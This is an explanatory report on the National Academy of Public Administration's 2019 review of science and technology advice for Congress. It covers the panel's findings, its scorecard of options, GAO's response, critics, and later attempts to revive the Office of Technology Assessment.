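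The outside review that Congress ordered could not settle the dispute because NAPA finished it in October 2019, a month before GAO published the irrigation assessment and two months before the first edition of the handbook. GAO has since reported favorably on its own progress, and it surveys congressional staff about how useful, clear and timely its reports are. Neither replaces an independent comparison of a sample of the assessments with OTA's.

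## The 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration

In 2018, Congress asked whether it needed a separate body for science advice. A five-member panel responded in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*, dated October 31, 2019, and released in mid-November. The panel advised Congress to strengthen GAO and CRS and to create a small advisory office of its own. It did not recommend bringing back OTA.

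Elizabeth Fretwell, a former city manager of Las Vegas, chaired the panel. The other members were James Hendler, a computer scientist; David Rejeski, who had run a foresight project at the Wilson Center; and two former federal budget officials, Kathleen Peroff and Michael McCord.

The panel wanted to start from what Congress needed, so its staff tried to interview the people who would use the advice, but had trouble finding enough of them. Some offices never replied to repeated requests, and others said they were too busy. Of the 127 people the panel's staff interviewed, 24 were current congressional staff and only one was a sitting member (Thomas, 2019, *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). That member, Bill Foster, was already campaigning for OTA.

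The panel took the silence as a sign of how little time Congress had for technical advice. That is plausible, but the silence also meant that the panel heard from too few of the people in Congress who would use such advice. The list of interviewees includes 40 people from GAO and CRS, the two agencies whose services the panel was judging, and CRS was also the study's client.

### Six kinds of help

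The panel used the interviews to list the science and technology help Congress wanted, then compared the list with the help Congress already received.

| Kind of help | Typical time | Gap the panel found |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers to factual questions | One hour to three weeks | None; CRS provides them |
| Networking: introductions to outside experts | Ongoing | Modest |
| Consultation: personal advice from an expert | Ongoing | Modest; CRS provides some |
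| Short- to medium-term reports of 3 to 20 pages | One to twelve months | Modest |
| Technology assessments of 50 to 200 pages | Twelve to 24 months | None; GAO provides them |
| Horizon scanning: a regular search for emerging technologies that may later need lawmakers' attention | Six to 18 months | Clear; no agency had the job |

Demand was highest for quick answers, introductions and personal advice. Staff wanted a standing roster of experts they could call, and several asked for something like a university course on subjects such as gene editing. The panel's model for shorter reports was the British Parliament's science office, which can produce a four- to six-page briefing from 20 or 30 interviews in under three months.

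Some members and staff also wanted experts to tell them plainly what to do. Several interviewees pointed to the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff help draft tax bills and estimate how much money they would raise. OTA's reports had set out options and left the choice to Congress, so reviving OTA would not have met this demand unless Congress had also changed how the office worked.

The panel's finding of no gap in technology assessment has weak support. Some interviewees thought GAO's assessments were good, others thought they lacked the depth of OTA's, and the panel found no agreement on how to measure quality. GAO was also still producing only about one assessment a year. The panel had reason to say that GAO was doing technology assessments, but not that GAO was giving Congress as much as OTA had.

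The gap in horizon scanning is better established, and it was the widest. GAO already tracked broad trends for its strategic plan and had recently opened a Center for Strategic Foresight, but it had no staff who systematically scanned science and technology for Congress. Demand for horizon scanning was less urgent than for the other kinds of help, despite a few "fierce champions" among members and staff.

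### The scorecard

The panel compared three ways to fill the gaps. Congress could strengthen GAO and CRS, create a new agency, or strengthen GAO and CRS and add an advisory office. The new agency would handle horizon scanning, shorter reports and networking, while GAO would keep technology assessment.

The panel rated each option on three criteria. Feasibility covered the cost and time needed to set up the option. Viability meant whether it would survive political changes and avoid duplicating other agencies' work. Desirability meant how well it would meet Congress's needs. The panel gave desirability more weight than the other two criteria but did not say how much more.

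The last two columns of the table show the ratings as numbers, with 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. These numbers are for illustration and did not come from the panel.

| Option | Feasibility | Viability | Desirability | Total, equal weights | Total, desirability doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | High | High | Medium | 8 | 10 |
| Create a new agency | Medium | Low | High | 6 | 9 |
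| Strengthen both and add an advisory office | Medium | High | High | 8 | 11 |

With equal weights, the advisory office adds nothing to the total, because its gain in desirability is offset by an equal loss in feasibility. It raises the total only when desirability counts for more. The new agency scores lowest under both weightings, but with desirability doubled it would tie for first at 11 if its viability were rated high instead of low. The case against a new agency therefore depends heavily on the judgment that it would be politically fragile.

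The panel had two main reasons for that judgment. First, Congress needs the Congressional Budget Office's analysis to complete a budget resolution, but it can pass laws without a science agency, so a new agency would struggle to become part of daily legislative work. Second, having three agencies in the field would make duplication and competition for money more likely.

Both reasons also count against the advisory office. Congress can legislate without an annual horizon scan, and the office would be a third body alongside GAO and CRS. The panel thought a small staff could adapt quickly to what Congress needed, and that a coordinating council would limit duplication. But Graves and Schuman (2020) argue in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that OTA was the easiest agency to cut in 1995 because it took up less than 1 percent of the legislative branch budget and had few defenders outside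 the committees it served. An office of ten people would be even easier to cut. If the third option's viability were only medium, it would score 10, the same as strengthening GAO and CRS alone.

Other ratings are less solid than they look in the table. The panel acknowledged that it had assumed a new agency would perform well, and called the assumption generous. It also had a modest agency in mind. On its feasibility scale, start-up costs of up to $8–10 million rated medium and anything higher rated low, so an OTA with its old budget of more than $20 million would have rated low.

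### What the panel asked for

The leaders of the House and Senate would jointly appoint a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor, someone eminent enough to be respected by scientists in government, universities and industry. The advisor's office would be in the Capitol and start with about $5 million a year and up to 10 full-time-equivalent staff. The office would publish an annual horizon scan, help major committees recruit their own science advisors, and pay those advisors from a central budget. The panel's wording leaves it unclear whether the $5 million would also cover their salaries.

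The advisor would have no authority over GAO or CRS but would chair a council where the two agencies could share their plans, with the National Academies also taking part. An independent organization would review the new arrangements two years after they were fully running. The panel wanted the reviewers to consider whether to combine all science support under the advisor's office, which still left open the possibility of a separate agency.

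The advisor's main task would be to improve what the panel called absorptive capacity, the ability of members and their staff to take in and use technical advice. By the panel's figures, standing committees lost 1,361 full-time staff, or 38 percent, between 1981 and 2015. In 2019, only 17 of the 535 members had a professional background related to science and technology, not counting medical professionals. Some interviewees thought the argument over OTA distracted from problems such as low pay and high turnover among congressional staff.

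According to the Congressional Research Service, Harvard's Belfer Center had reached a similar conclusion before the panel, in September 2019, and an earlier Belfer report had proposed a Congressional Futures Office inside Congress.

The panel also suggested more hearings, more open debate on the floor and more science fellowships. Fellowships are fairly easy to expand. More hearings and open debate would require party leaders to give up some control over floor time and members to find hours they say they do not have. An advisor with ten staff could do little about either obstacle.

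For GAO, the panel recommended five changes. GAO has acted on most of them at least in part.

| Change the panel wanted | What GAO has done |
|---|---|
| Create a core team that works only on technology assessments and shorter reports, not audits | Promised in 2019 to let some staff focus mainly on assessments and technical help, but still mixes assessment and audit staff |
| Improve assessments through wider peer review, and use outside networks to finish them faster | Published a handbook on methods; time remains one of its main challenges |
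| Produce more short- and medium-term reports | Publishes two-page Spotlights and some shorter assessments |
| Build ties with scientists and help Congress reach them | Set up an outside advisory council; its Chief Scientist holds weekly office hours for congressional staff |
| Keep giving committees priority, but make its services better known to everyone in Congress | Kept its rules on requests and assigned "ambassadors" to members without leadership posts |

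The table is better evidence that GAO and the panel agreed than that GAO followed the panel's advice, because GAO had already published its first Spotlights, in September 2019, and was already writing the handbook when the report came out.

The panel cared most about the core team. It thought that people who did no auditing could develop their own culture, and that separating them would protect the independence of GAO's audits. But it let GAO propose another solution if a separate team proved impractical, so GAO could keep the mixed arrangement without openly rejecting the advice. Some people the panel consulted had pointed out that junior members of Congress could not easily use GAO's services. The fifth change did little about that, since those members would hear more about GAO but still could not order an assessment.

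### Critics and the December hearing

At a release event for the report on November 20, Yuri Beckelman, deputy chief of staff to Representative Mark Takano, objected to the panel's political forecast. He said it was up to Congress to decide whether it could defend a revived OTA: "It is our job to figure out how to defend it." Thomas reports that Beckelman also thought an OTA with a bipartisan board would be much easier to defend than the proposed advisor's office.

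OTA's history partly supports his view. Ted Stevens and Chuck Grassley, Republican senators who had both served on OTA's board, defended the agency in the 1995 debate. The advisor's office would have had no board members to defend it in this way. But OTA lost its funding anyway, so a board offers partial protection at best.

Schuman and Graves (2019) published a more detailed critique in December, *Evaluating the 2019 NAPA Report on S&T Policy Assessment*. The panel had interviewed both of them, and that spring they had organized a letter supporting OTA. According to the Congressional Research Service, they praised the panel for looking beyond technology assessment to Congress's ability to use advice. But they doubted that GAO's culture could accommodate horizon scanning or questions of ethics and other nontechnical values. They also asked how the advisor would choose topics, who would oversee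 the office and what legal powers it would have.

These were reasonable questions about a body whose chances of survival the panel had rated highly. Schuman and Graves also complained that the panel wanted to expand CRS without comparing its capacity in science with the demand for it. The panel had a partial excuse, because much of CRS's work for Congress is confidential and the panel's staff could not examine it.

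The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology took up the review at a hearing on December 5 (*Experts Needed*, 2019). The panel sent one of its members, McCord, who said in his written testimony, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), that the panel had interviewed every other witness at the hearing.

A member asked why the panel had not recommended restoring OTA or something like it. McCord replied that the panel did not think it was a terrible idea, but that "for 25 years Congress has chosen not to do that." He doubted that Congress would sustain an agency it had so often declined to fund. His concern was fair, because assessments take a year or more and an agency with an insecure budget will find it hard to hire good people. But his reasoning was circular as an answer to what Congress needs, because Congress had asked for outside advice on whether to create a separate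 body, and part of the answer was that Congress had not created one.

In its 2020 report on OTA, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the panel did not evaluate reviving the agency. Panel members had said much the same after the panel's report came out, explaining that Congress had made clear it wanted GAO to do technology assessment. The panel's own report is less clear. Its research principles include considering a new version of OTA designed to fill current gaps, and a footnote to the scorecard treats "refunding OTA" and the "new agency" as the same thing. When the panel restated its instructions, it gave OTA as an example of a separate entity, although the conferees had not mentioned OTA in that sentence.

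But the agency the panel scored would not have done technology assessments, which were OTA's main work. It was not the agency OTA's supporters wanted, yet the panel marked it down partly because of what had happened to OTA. CRS's statement is too broad if it means that the panel ignored the idea altogether. It is right on the point that mattered most to both camps, because the panel never compared a revived OTA with GAO as a producer of technology assessments.

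### What Congress did next

When the report came out, OTA's supporters were closer to bringing the agency back than they had been in years. In July 2019 the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, a bipartisan panel, had unanimously recommended reviving and updating it. The House had also passed a spending bill for fiscal 2020 with $6 million to restart it. Senate appropriators included no money for OTA in their bill and said they were waiting for the NAPA report.

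The final law had no money for OTA. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* attributes this largely to the review. The timing fits, since the senators had said they were waiting for the report, and it gave them no reason to change their minds. But they had also praised GAO's new team, and might well have preferred it to OTA whatever the panel said.

Congress does not appear to have created the advisor's office or the coordinating council either. The two-year review was supposed to follow the office's opening, so nothing triggered it. Congress got something close to the first option on the scorecard, a stronger GAO without the advisory office. The panel had rated that option only medium for meeting Congress's needs. GAO has taken on some of the horizon scanning itself, including a paper on technology trends in April 2026, but no one has taken on finding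 and paying for science advisors across the committees.

In January 2020, Graves and Schuman, who still wanted a separate office, proposed dividing OTA's old work between STAA and a small new Technology Assessment Service. STAA would do most of the work, concentrating on federal programs and spending, and Congress would give it more money and more independence within GAO. The new service would look further ahead and scan for emerging technologies. Graves and Schuman estimated that slightly less than half of STAA's resources went to technology assessment, which helps explain why they wanted a second body that did no audits.

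Graves and Schuman's plan fits the panel's findings better than the panel's scorecard might suggest, because it would put a new office where the gap was clearest and leave GAO's work in place. The plan would still face the political risks the panel feared for any new agency. Graves and Schuman also warned that a new office would not be enough, because committees had too few experienced staff to use its work.

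The other route was to amend the 1972 act. In September 2019 Takano and Foster in the House, with Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, introduced a bill to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and make it faster and more open to ordinary members. Its sponsors later revived the idea. The Office of Senator Luján's *Office of Technology Assessment IE Act one pager* (2023) explains that any member could request an assessment, though the board would still decide whether to start it. The office would also have to share preliminary findings during a study and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid overlap.

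Staff could give briefings and informal advice without the board's approval, according to the Office of Representative Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act one pager*. This would address the old complaints that OTA was slow and served only committee leaders. It would also bring the office closer to providing the personal advice that the panel's interviewees had wanted most.

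The redesign did not gain Republican support in the House. FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), an entry in a science policy news service's bill tracker, lists 11 cosponsors, all Democrats, for the version introduced that July. The entry shows no further action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.
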